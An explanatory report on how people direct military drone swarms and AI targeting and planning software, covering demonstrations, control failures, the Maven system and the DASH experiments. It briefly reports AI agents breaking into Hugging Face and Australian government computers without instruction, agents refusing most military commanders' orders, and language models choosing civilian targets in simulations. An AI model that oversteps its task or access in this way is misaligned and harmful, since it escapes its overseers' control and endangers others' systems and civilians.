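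Attacks are harder to combine into one command than movements. If a person must approve each attack and needs 30 seconds to look at the picture and decide, that person can approve at most 120 attacks an hour, whether the group has ten drones or 200. Better navigation lengthens neglect time but does not raise this limit. With 270 seconds of neglect time, the formula again gives ten drones, even at 30 seconds of attention each. But each drone can attack only once every five minutes, so the group still makes at most 120 attacks an hour.

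Requiring an operator to approve each attack limits the useful size of an attacking group, though it hardly affects a group that only searches. To use a larger attacking group, a force can add people to approve attacks, shorten each check, or let one approval cover several attacks. In Maryland, one button press released five drones, but all five were aimed at the same tank, so the operator had only one target to judge. If five drones attack five different vehicles, one press covers five judgements. This can be reasonable if the operator has watched the vehicles arrive as one military column. If the vehicles are scattered around a town, the operator saves time mainly by looking at each one less carefully.

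### What operators and software did in the demonstrations

#### Perdix, 2016

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. According to the US Department of Defense, the swarm had no leader. Every drone communicated with every other, and the group made decisions collectively, changed formation and adjusted when drones joined or left. William Roper, who headed the office that ran the test, described the drones as "sharing one distributed brain". He also said people would always be in the loop in the department's future battle networks.

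The department did not describe what an operator did during the Perdix flight. The flight is therefore good evidence that about a hundred drones could coordinate in the air ten years ago, but it reveals little about how well one person could have directed them.

#### OFFSET, 2017–2021

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to study how one person could direct a swarm. DARPA envisaged small infantry units using up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. At the final experiment at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the Raytheon and Northrop teams fielded more than 300 robots between them, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated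 ones. Northrop's operator controlled 174 drones, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Raytheon, Northrop Demonstrate Single-User Drone Swarm During DARPA Experiment*. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) records that Raytheon's team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but brought 183, including 44 ground robots.

Raytheon's operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the mock town. Before the mission, the team had written a plan in phases and tested it in simulation. The commander loaded the plan and triggered each phase, such as a drone survey of one district, when conditions seemed right. Between phases, the commander could order extra "tactics", such as surrounding a building or exploring its interior. Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University who worked on the project, compared this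 to choosing a play "like a quarterback would in the NFL" (engineers.scot, *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person*, 2024).

The software picked the vehicles, planned their routes around buildings and power lines, and sent in replacements for drones with low batteries. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN said the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals".

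Most of the "enemies" in the town were printed codes that the robots' cameras could read easily. The codes clearly identified hostile fighters, so the commanders did not have to judge whether a person at a window was a fighter or a civilian, which is the hardest judgement in a real attack.

Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked. Wearable sensors recorded signals such as heart-rate variability and posture, and an algorithm combined them with speech, noise levels and a model of visual work to estimate overall workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were above the threshold for overload, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

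The study shows that one person could direct such a swarm, most of the time without being overloaded. But it had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it several hours a week, so the results may not apply to a tired infantry soldier with a week's training. The researchers also trained the algorithm on people doing a different task in a laboratory, because they could not build a workload model for the field exercise in advance.

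An average over whole shifts can also hide short periods of overload. IEEE Spectrum reported that controllers were overloaded only 3% of the time, but Adams and colleagues write that the workload estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold. The overload therefore came in many short bursts. If those bursts came when several robots met opponents at once, a low average would not reassure a commander who had to approve attacks.

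Other people took over some of the work that the single operator no longer did. During the Raytheon missions, people changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the enemy had "neutralised". Northrop designed its interface for three roles: commanders who followed the overall situation, operators who issued the tactics, and engineers who diagnosed faulty robots. At Fort Campbell, its programmers wrote a new landing tactic, tested it in simulation within two hours and used it with more than 70 aircraft the same day.

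#### Camp Blanding and Swarm Forge, January 2026

Accounts of the strike at Camp Blanding in Florida differ. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) dates it to 8 January and describes four drones, some carrying explosives, flying towards inflatable tanks. One acted as leader and guided the other three to their targets. Auterion's press release, as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), dates it to 13 January and describes three drones, each with an armour-piercing warhead and its own target.

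Auterion may have counted only the drones that struck and left out the leader. The two dates could belong to separate flights at the same event. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

The accounts agree that there was a single operator. According to Auterion, this person assigned the objectives and authorised the use of the warheads, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, keeping the drones apart and the final approach. A defence official told DefenseScoop that one operator commanded three types of drone through a common communication system and that the drones struck almost simultaneously. When asked, the official did not say whether or how the drones had used AI. Drones can fly in formation and follow a leader by fixed rules, so the strike alone does not show that AI was involved.

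The demonstration was an early part of Swarm Forge, a project in which elite military units and technology companies test ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. The June trial with the white pickups came later in the same project. Auterion had already used its swarm software with larger groups of drones. Inside Unmanned Systems mentions a swarm of 20 aircraft at a US Army exercise in Hawaii and a December 2025 test in Munich in which two fixed-wing drones did reconnaissance and eight small drones attacked. Both tests also used live payloads, according to the same article. The Florida demonstration added a lethal strike by one operator on several targets, but used fewer aircraft.

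#### Salisbury Plain, 2026

Australian, British and US soldiers tested a swarm of search drones on Salisbury Plain in England under AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), they launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The operators gave the swarm an area of interest and a type of mission. The software then divided up the area, flew the drones over each part and sent pictures back to the soldiers' devices.

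The soldiers searched for targets in woodland, in almost continuous rain. Engineers retrained the recognition models in the field and exchanged them between the three countries, and the software improved as people repeatedly identified and confirmed what it had found. The soldiers therefore still had a lot of checking to do, but they no longer had to plan a search pattern for each drone.

#### The British eight-aircraft demonstrator, 2026

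On 28 April 2026 a group of companies led by Applied Intuition UK flew eight quadcopters near Usk in Wales. Operators directed the mission from a shipping container, about 80 km behind the front line in the exercise's scenario, and from a vehicle closer to it. The companies want software to control the swarm while a single operator supervises it and people decide on any use of lethal force, according to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). At the demonstration, each drone also had its own human pilot. Applied Intuition UK's Guy Hennings Haahr told Janes that this was a safety requirement for the event and would not apply in real operations.

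The pilots were a sensible precaution, but because of them the flight did not test whether one person could handle eight drones when something went wrong. The British Army has since had a better opportunity to find out. In September, the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with an eight-aircraft swarm. The experiments focused on reconnaissance and used one system from Applied Intuition's group and another from Saab-owned BlueBear. Dstl has not published how many operators the swarm needed or how often they had to intervene.

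### How control breaks down

#### Lost links

Northrop's team first connected its robots by ordinary Wi-Fi and found large dead zones between the concrete buildings. It then switched to a mesh network, in which each robot passes on messages for the others, so a robot inside a building can reach the operator through one at the door. But with the standard messaging software, the network became practically unusable beyond a few tens of robots because too many radios were transmitting at once.

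If each of 200 robots sends its position separately to the other 199, one round of updates takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 transmissions. Northrop's replacement let a robot send one message to the whole group, which cuts this to about 200, plus any relayed messages. So the radio network can limit the size of a swarm, just as the operator's attention can. These failures came from concrete and the robots' own radio traffic, and an enemy jammer would make both problems worse.

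A drone that loses its link usually has to return home, land or carry on with its last order, which the operator can no longer cancel. Northrop's operator had an emergency command, sent over a separate channel, that made every aircraft land at once. This was a useful safeguard in a test, but it could not stop one drone and leave the rest flying, and it also needed a working radio link.

#### Stale data

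Even with a working network, each drone acts on slightly old information about the others. A drone flying at 15 metres per second is 300 metres from the position it reported 20 seconds ago. Raytheon's display showed whether a vehicle's data was up to date, and the Raytheon team treated all reported positions as approximate because of satellite-navigation errors.

Designers also have to decide when software should delete old information. Northrop's ground robots kept two maps. In the map of their immediate surroundings, an obstacle disappeared if no sensor had detected it for a while. In the map of the whole mission area, it stayed until a robot scanned the area again. A wall recorded long ago is probably still there, but a report of a military truck in a farmyard may be wrong within minutes, and a family car may be parked there by the time a drone arrives. If the software deletes reports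 too quickly, though, the group keeps losing targets it has already found.

#### Shared mistakes

In Northrop's swarm, every robot broadcast what it detected, and all the others stored the report and could act on it. This sharing is a large part of a swarm's value, because when one drone finds something, the rest don't have to search for it. However, a wrong identification also reaches the whole group.

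Suppose six drones each look at a tractor, and each has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A group that accepts any member's report therefore makes this mistake more than five times as often as a single drone. If the software requires two drones to agree, the chance falls to about 0.6%, lower than the 2% for a single drone.

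Drones that run the same recognition software tend to make the same mistakes. If a tractor looks like a military vehicle to one drone, it will probably look like one to the next drone that sees it from a similar angle. The second report then adds little evidence, and an operator who sees six drones marking the same object may mistake one error for six confirmations. A different type of sensor or a person looking at the image is a better check. Exchanging models between countries, as the AUKUS partners did, has the same drawback, because a flaw in one country's model can spread to the others along with the improvements.

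#### The operator loses track

Designers hide detail to make a large swarm manageable. Raytheon's commander saw the vehicles in each group in the same colour, could hide whole classes of object, and had to point at a vehicle to see what it was doing. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to look at individual drones, for instance to find out why one has failed.

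Software can direct the operator's attention to the drone that seems to need it most. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may make it harder for the operator to understand the situation, because the operator did not choose that drone and may not know why the software selected it. The software can also select the wrong one. For example, a program that looks for robots making no progress will keep presenting one with a broken wheel to the operator, although it may be best to abandon that robot.

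Hunt and colleagues tested how well people keep track when a swarm changes size. In two online studies, a total of 34 people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people tended to find a given number of drones more tiring if they had just watched a slightly larger group. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

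This suggests that operators may have the most trouble when many drones join at once, for example when two groups merge, but the evidence is modest. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would push workload ratings further from normal, but the differences faded. They take this to mean that a big change "resets" the operator, though noisy ratings from a small number of people could produce the same result. They also point out that software can do most of this monitoring, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and handling unexpected problems.

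Losing track matters most when the software reassigns an attack. In the search example, drone A took over drone C's task but could not start it until 19 minutes after the planned time. If the task had been an attack that the operator had approved for drone C, the software would need a rule on whether the approval passed to drone A. If it did pass, the attack could continue without more work for the operator. But the operator approved an attack on what was there at the time, and 19 minutes later other people may be near the target. Asking for a new approval is safer, but it takes another 30 seconds of the operator's attention, probably just when the group has lost an aircraft and other drones need help too.

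## How software plans missions and proposes targets

Before an operator approves an attack, headquarters staff have often collected reports on the target, compared it with others, chosen a weapon and drafted a plan. The operator usually sees only the end of this process. Decision-support systems, which are software that sorts information and proposes targets or plans to a person who decides, can now do part of the work at every stage.

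The best-documented system for planning missions and proposing targets is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to bring AI to US forces. The system combines maps, sensor data, target management and strike orders.

### From sensor data to a proposed strike

A headquarters receives drone video, satellite pictures, radar data, intercepted signals and written documents, often in incompatible formats. Before Maven, analysts consulted a separate system for each and sometimes worked from printouts made at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven merges the feeds on one map. The version at US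 Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Merging saves a great deal of time but can hide mistakes. If the software wrongly treats two vehicles as one, the planner sees a single marker and has no reason to doubt it.

Recognition software then flags objects, as it does on a drone, by drawing a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts using Maven mostly check the boxes and correct the labels. Analysts used to find these objects by watching the video, but during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces had more cameras than trained analysts, and some footage went unwatched. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures its satellites took in a day.

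The staff must next reduce the flagged objects to those they may lawfully attack and rank them. An officer does this by reading the commander's priorities, checking the no-strike list and judging how soon each target will leave. Software can do it by calculating a score. Suppose a planner gives a rocket launcher a value of 10 and a supply truck a value of 4, and the program multiplies each value by the chance that the target will still be there when an aircraft arrives. With a 30% chance, the launcher scores 3. With a 90% chance, the truck scores 3.6 and ranks first. If the planner had given the launcher a value of 13, it would have scored 3.9 and ranked first instead. Choosing between 10 and 13 is a judgement about the campaign, but in the program it may look like a technical setting that somebody entered months ago.

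Matching a target to a weapon used to take more manual work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled people moving detections between eight or nine systems. In Maven, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a given strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS describes this ranking in some detail but mentions no similar ranking of targets, so it is less clear how far Maven decides the order of targets.

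A course of action is a candidate plan put before a commander, setting out which forces go where, in what order and with what support. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's work on battle-management software, gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. Officers traditionally worked out a few such plans by hand. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now help draft them. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield in ordinary English, received proposed courses of action and moved parts of one forward in the same window. The demonstration showed planned features, so it is weak evidence of what Maven does today, although a former technology chief of the programme has since described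 similar uses.

Finally, someone with authority approves or rejects the proposal. Officers used to pass proposals up the chain of command by hand, a process that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes as inefficient and prone to error. Maven carries the proposal from the analyst to the decision-maker and on to the unit that fires. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, chooses an aircraft, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program.

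### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for how much staff work this software saves comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024 and is now dated. Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. According to Probasco, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is regarded by many as the most efficient in US military history.

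Even if the true saving was much smaller than a hundredfold, it would be large. But the CSET study doesn't report how many targets each cell handled or how many mistakes each made. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was training, at first in simulations and later with live fire at practice targets. Satellites and networks had also improved in the two decades between the war and the training. To isolate the effect of Maven, somebody would have to give similar staffs the same scenario with and without it. The 20 people presumably don't include the engineers, and at least 21 companies helped develop the system.

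Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. If all 20 people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If only five of them had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds. A person may well dismiss an obvious tractor in 18 seconds, but nobody can carry out all the checks in the target step that fast. The goal only makes sense if software or other staff have settled most of the questions beforehand.

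### Comparing plans by people and machines

The US Air Force has run the kind of comparison that the CSET figure lacks, though only for a small part of the work, in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams of programmers watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets, and have about two weeks to build tools for the managers.

In the first DASH, held in 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said that planning became seven times faster without more mistakes. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the battle managers used the software second.

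The second, in the summer of 2025, tested "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude gives the speeds in the table below. The third, in September 2025, covered wider plans, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley gives the results in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

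| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH-3, plans judged workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The Air Force judged the plans itself in both cases. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy in DASH-2 as "on par" with that of people. But Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release a few days earlier.

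The software in DASH-2 produced each plan about 400 times faster than people did, but much of that advantage disappears when somebody has to check the results. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan for subtle errors, ten machine plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than people needed to write three of their own. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to read one company's output. Large numbers of options are therefore useful mainly if software also discards most of them.

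The 97% in DASH-3 is the most impressive result but needs the most qualification. It is the figure for the best tool, while the 48% is for the human teams in general. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data beforehand. People forgot some of this under pressure, while the best software retained it. People at the company behind the winning tool had also done a good deal of preparation, converting all the spreadsheets and text into a form its program could read.

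The organisers used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and people added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent them. Henley does not say how many plans the judges assessed or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

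These limits make the gap between 48% and 97% a poor estimate of how software would compare with an experienced staff on a familiar problem. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that software with well-prepared data can draft usable plans when people are overloaded, which is when a headquarters would most want help. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

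Even when 97% of plans are workable, somebody still has to check them. If errors are independent, the chance that every plan in a set of ten is workable is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. About one set in four therefore contains at least one bad plan, and the commander doesn't know which sets those are.

In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, the Air Force linked software from three companies. The first program identified objects, the second matched them to available forces, and the third generated courses of action. A battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Linking tools also lets errors build up. If each of the three is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the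 time. When the first program misidentifies an object, the third may produce an otherwise sound plan for attacking the wrong one.

Another DASH followed in July 2026 and again covered recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) gives no accuracy figures for it.

### A planning model in charge of drones

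In the DASH experiments, the software stopped after producing a plan. But Scout AI, a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, connected a planning model directly to vehicles and an armed drone. It filmed a test in central California and made it public in February 2026.

Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, relays Wired's report of how the system worked. After a person entered an order, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission and divided it into tasks. It passed the tasks to smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters, on a driverless off-road vehicle and on the drones. The smaller models acted as AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps by operating other software. They sent commands to the driving and flight systems. The vehicle drove to a set point and released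 the drones, and one of them flew to an unarmed test truck and blew it up.

Scout AI (2026) adds that the large model reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle accepts, so the company doesn't have to alter the flight controls. After one drone identified the truck, the software redirected the others and changed their tasks. In older systems, engineers had to write rules for such changes in advance.

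The procedure required no human input after approval of the plan. Scout AI states in its press release that the software submits its plan to the commander before carrying it out. The system then completed the attack "without real-time human intervention", according to Jacobs. The company says that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", but in the terms used here, the operator was in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the attack.

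The person probably also chose the target. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield" as an example of the commands that Scout AI has demonstrated. If the order was like this one, a person decided that the truck should be attacked, and the software worked out how to get there, decided which object matched the description and chose when to strike. The software's decisions matter too, because the commander approved the plan before a drone had found the truck and so could not take account of anyone who had since walked up to it, or of a second blue truck nearby.

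Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the University of Pennsylvania, told Wired that the United States needs to work on such uses of AI to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably. The company expects the system to need at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy. Its test shows that a language model can turn a sentence into a coordinated attack on a chosen object, but does not include an error rate.

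### Language models and the limits on targets

A planning model can do its task competently and still propose something unlawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three widely available language models for this: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The models played nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Over several turns in each simulation, they chose actions from a catalogue, and another model worked out the consequences.

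Drinkall counted how often the models chose civilian targets and how often they chose "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between civilian objects and military objectives. Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm a model would allow, using a metric adapted from the non-combatant casualty value in military doctrine.

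All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that behaves acceptably at the start of a crisis may therefore propose more harmful actions later, which a short test could miss. Because the models differ, the choice of supplier also partly determines which plans a staff will see.

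The results are much weaker evidence about the systems that armed forces use. Drinkall tested general-purpose models without military adaptation and does not claim to predict how adapted systems would behave. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. None of the three was Claude, which ran Maven's language functions at the time of CSIS's account. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is now in dispute with the Pentagon. A model playing a whole nation also makes choices that a staff tool would never face, and in a headquarters a lawyer or commander might reject the unlawful ones. The benchmark is better used as a test that a force should run on its own system before relying on it.

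General-purpose models can also fail by refusing orders. Defense One (2026) reports on a paper in which agents based on well-known language models rejected about 98% of orders from military commanders. This is consistent with Drinkall's result, because the same model can refuse a direct order but choose a similar action when it plays a nation in a simulation. Developers can train a model to refuse less, but the army that buys it then needs to find out which orders it no longer refuses, and whether any of them are unlawful.

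### Maven and the Pentagon's agents in late 2026

Maven has become part of everyday work in US headquarters. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. An agreement of 1 October lets every Marine Corps command use it, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Previously, only certain commands had access, and only on a network for secret information. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

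Much of this use does not involve choosing targets. Marines file routine situation reports in Maven. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, used agents in Maven to summarise the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four to five staff hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The article relays a single official's account and found no independent confirmation. The official also said about half of the 33 tools the command built early in the Iran war were still in use.

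The Pentagon has since funded AI agents for the rest of the planning process. In 2025 it awarded the Thunderforge project to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge is meant to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames, with people overseeing the work. In January 2026 the department started Agent Network, which covers decision support "from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain" (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), published in June, describes a tool that would also use agents to propose targets.

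How much the agents may do without a person is still changing. At Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, staff decide task by task whether an agent can work alone. In October 2026 its commander said a person was still in the loop for all the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

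Staff who supervise agents need to know that an agent will stay within its task. In 2026, general-purpose AI agents that had not been told to attack anything broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and into Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security. Computing power is also a limit. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference in September 2026 that it was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges and that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, Harper reports.

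### What a ranked list leaves out

The Pentagon responds to concerns about these tools by saying that they only advise. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This may well be accurate about who gives the order, but it is less convincing about who decides what to attack.

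Human approval can catch wrongly included targets much more easily than wrongly omitted ones. Suppose software flags 200 objects and shows a commander only the ten with the highest scores. The commander decides about those ten, but the software has in practice excluded the other 190. A careful commander can remove a school bus from the list, but cannot add an important missile launcher that the software ranked 40th, because nothing on the screen shows that the launcher exists.

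An omission can lead to deaths as well as the loss of military advantage. A target list might include a command post in a town but leave out one far from any houses that would have served the commander's purpose as well. A list of courses of action might leave out a less violent option. If plans rank higher the sooner they lead to a strike, a plan to wait until a truck has left a village will rank near the bottom, and the commander may choose between five ways of hitting it immediately. Ohlund has said that the aim is to present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". Whoever sets the criteria for quality has considerable influence over what the commander orders.

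Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders have never seen everything. Staff officers have always decided which reports to pass on, and generals seldom hear about the plans their staff rejected. In Iraq and Afghanistan, whole recordings went unwatched, so nothing in them reached commanders. People also make mistakes. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives older test results in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, and the people in DASH-3 forgot parts of their instructions.

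This reply is strong where software examines material that nobody would otherwise have seen. Software that misses half the real targets in unwatched footage still finds the other half. The reply is weaker where software replaces a person who was doing the job reasonably well. In the same tests, Maven identified only about 60% of objects correctly, and it did worse away from the deserts that dominated its training data, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The developers have probably improved it since, but a force would need current figures for its own terrain to know whether the software filters better than its analysts do.

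Human and software filters also fail differently. When an officer leaves a target off the list, the commander can ask why, and another officer who noticed the same report may object. If every headquarters uses the same program, the same kind of target can disappear from all their lists at once, and with 20 people in a cell instead of 2,000, fewer can notice the omission.

Software has one advantage here, because it can keep a complete record of what it discarded, and staff could check a random sample of that record. In the example above, suppose three of the 190 discarded objects should have been on the list. If an analyst checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 29%, which is too low to protect the commander from a mistake on that list. But if analysts do the same for ten similar lists, the chance of finding at least one wrongly discarded target is about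 97%. If they find one, the staff will know that the ranking needs correcting.

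## What a demonstration proves and what it leaves untested

An audience that watches one flight can miss even a common fault in a drone, because one flight is a very small sample. The Maryland flight showed that Auterion's software could keep five quadcopters aimed at five parts of a tank over 200 metres, at least once, in clear weather and without opposition. It did not test how often the drones would miss in a hundred attempts, how they would behave under attack, or what they would do in a street full of civilian cars.

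Sellers can report a success accurately and still give a misleading impression of reliability. Swarm Aero (2026), a US start-up that makes software for controlling uncrewed aircraft and boats, announced "100% live-fire target hits (3/3)" after a US Navy experiment at Key West, Florida. Three attempts are too few to establish how reliable the system is.

### The main demonstrations compared

| Demonstration | Drones | Target | Charge | Jamming | People's role | Who reported it |
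|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, October 2016 | 103 | None | None | Not reported | Not described | US Department of Defense |
| OFFSET, November 2021 | More than 300 robots in two teams | Printed codes in a mock town | None | Not reported | One commander per team started each phase | DARPA, the contractors and their researchers |
| Munich, December 2025 | 10 | Not reported | Live | Not reported | Supervised the attack | Auterion |
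| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | 3 or 4 | Inflatable tanks | Live | Not reported | One operator assigned targets and authorised warheads | Auterion and a defence official |
| Swedish test, January 2026 | 1 | Armoured engineering vehicle | Live | Not reported | Set the map and priorities; a pilot stood by | Scaleout, through the press |
| Scout AI, made public February 2026 | Several, with a driverless vehicle | Unarmed truck | Live | Not reported | Approved the plan | Scout AI and Wired |
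| Wales, April 2026 | 8 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Operators supervised; each drone also had a pilot | Applied Intuition UK, to Janes |
| Key West, announced June 2026 | Seven types of craft, in the air and at sea | Not described | Live | Not reported | One operator commanded the craft | Swarm Aero |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | Not reported | Military vehicles among civilian ones | Not reported | Not reported | Commanders confirmed or rejected each target | A defence official, to Bloomberg |
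| Salisbury Plain, 2026 | Up to 6 | Objects in woodland | None | Not reported | Soldiers set the area and confirmed finds | Australian Department of Defence |
| Maryland, reported August 2026 | 5 | Parked tank | Chalk | Not reported | One operator chose the tank and aim points | A Bloomberg reporter who watched |

The jamming column contains no information. Armed forces sometimes keep such results secret, but a company whose drones had flown through heavy jamming would probably mention it, so most likely nobody jammed them. This is a large omission for software meant to withstand jamming.

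Descriptions of people's roles often lack detail too. Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* reports that the ten drones in the December test found, confirmed and attacked their targets under human supervision. It does not explain what the supervisors could see or how late they could stop an attack.

Many of the targets were parked, inflatable or printed on paper, so hitting them did not show that the drones could hit a target that takes cover or shoots back. Meier had bought the Maryland tank online, according to InternetUA, so his engineers could practise on it in the same field as often as they liked. That is sensible engineering, but success after such practice is weak evidence of how the drones would do against an unfamiliar vehicle.

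Familiar ground also makes a demonstration easier. Raytheon's OFFSET team wrote its plan for the mock town in advance and tested it in simulation, whereas a crew at the front may have to work from a map that shelling has made out of date.

Safety pilots' interventions can hide failures from the audience. If a pilot takes over six times during a flight and no drone crashes, the flight looks the same as one in which nobody touched the controls. The organisers in Wales did not publish how often each of the eight pilots intervened, which would have been useful evidence.

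Selective footage can exaggerate a system's reliability even more. Suppose a drone hits its target half the time. The chance of three hits in three attempts is 0.5³, or one in eight. If a company films three attempts on each of five days, the chance of three hits on at least one day is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%. If that happens, the company can publish a genuine, unedited video of that day's attempts. Nothing suggests that Swarm Aero did this at Key West, but a reader of a press release usually cannot rule it out.

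Most of the accounts in the table come from the companies selling the systems or the government offices paying for them. The Swarm Forge result is a useful exception in content, because an official volunteered that the software had mistakenly proposed civilian pickups. The public did not learn how many times this happened or out of how many proposals.

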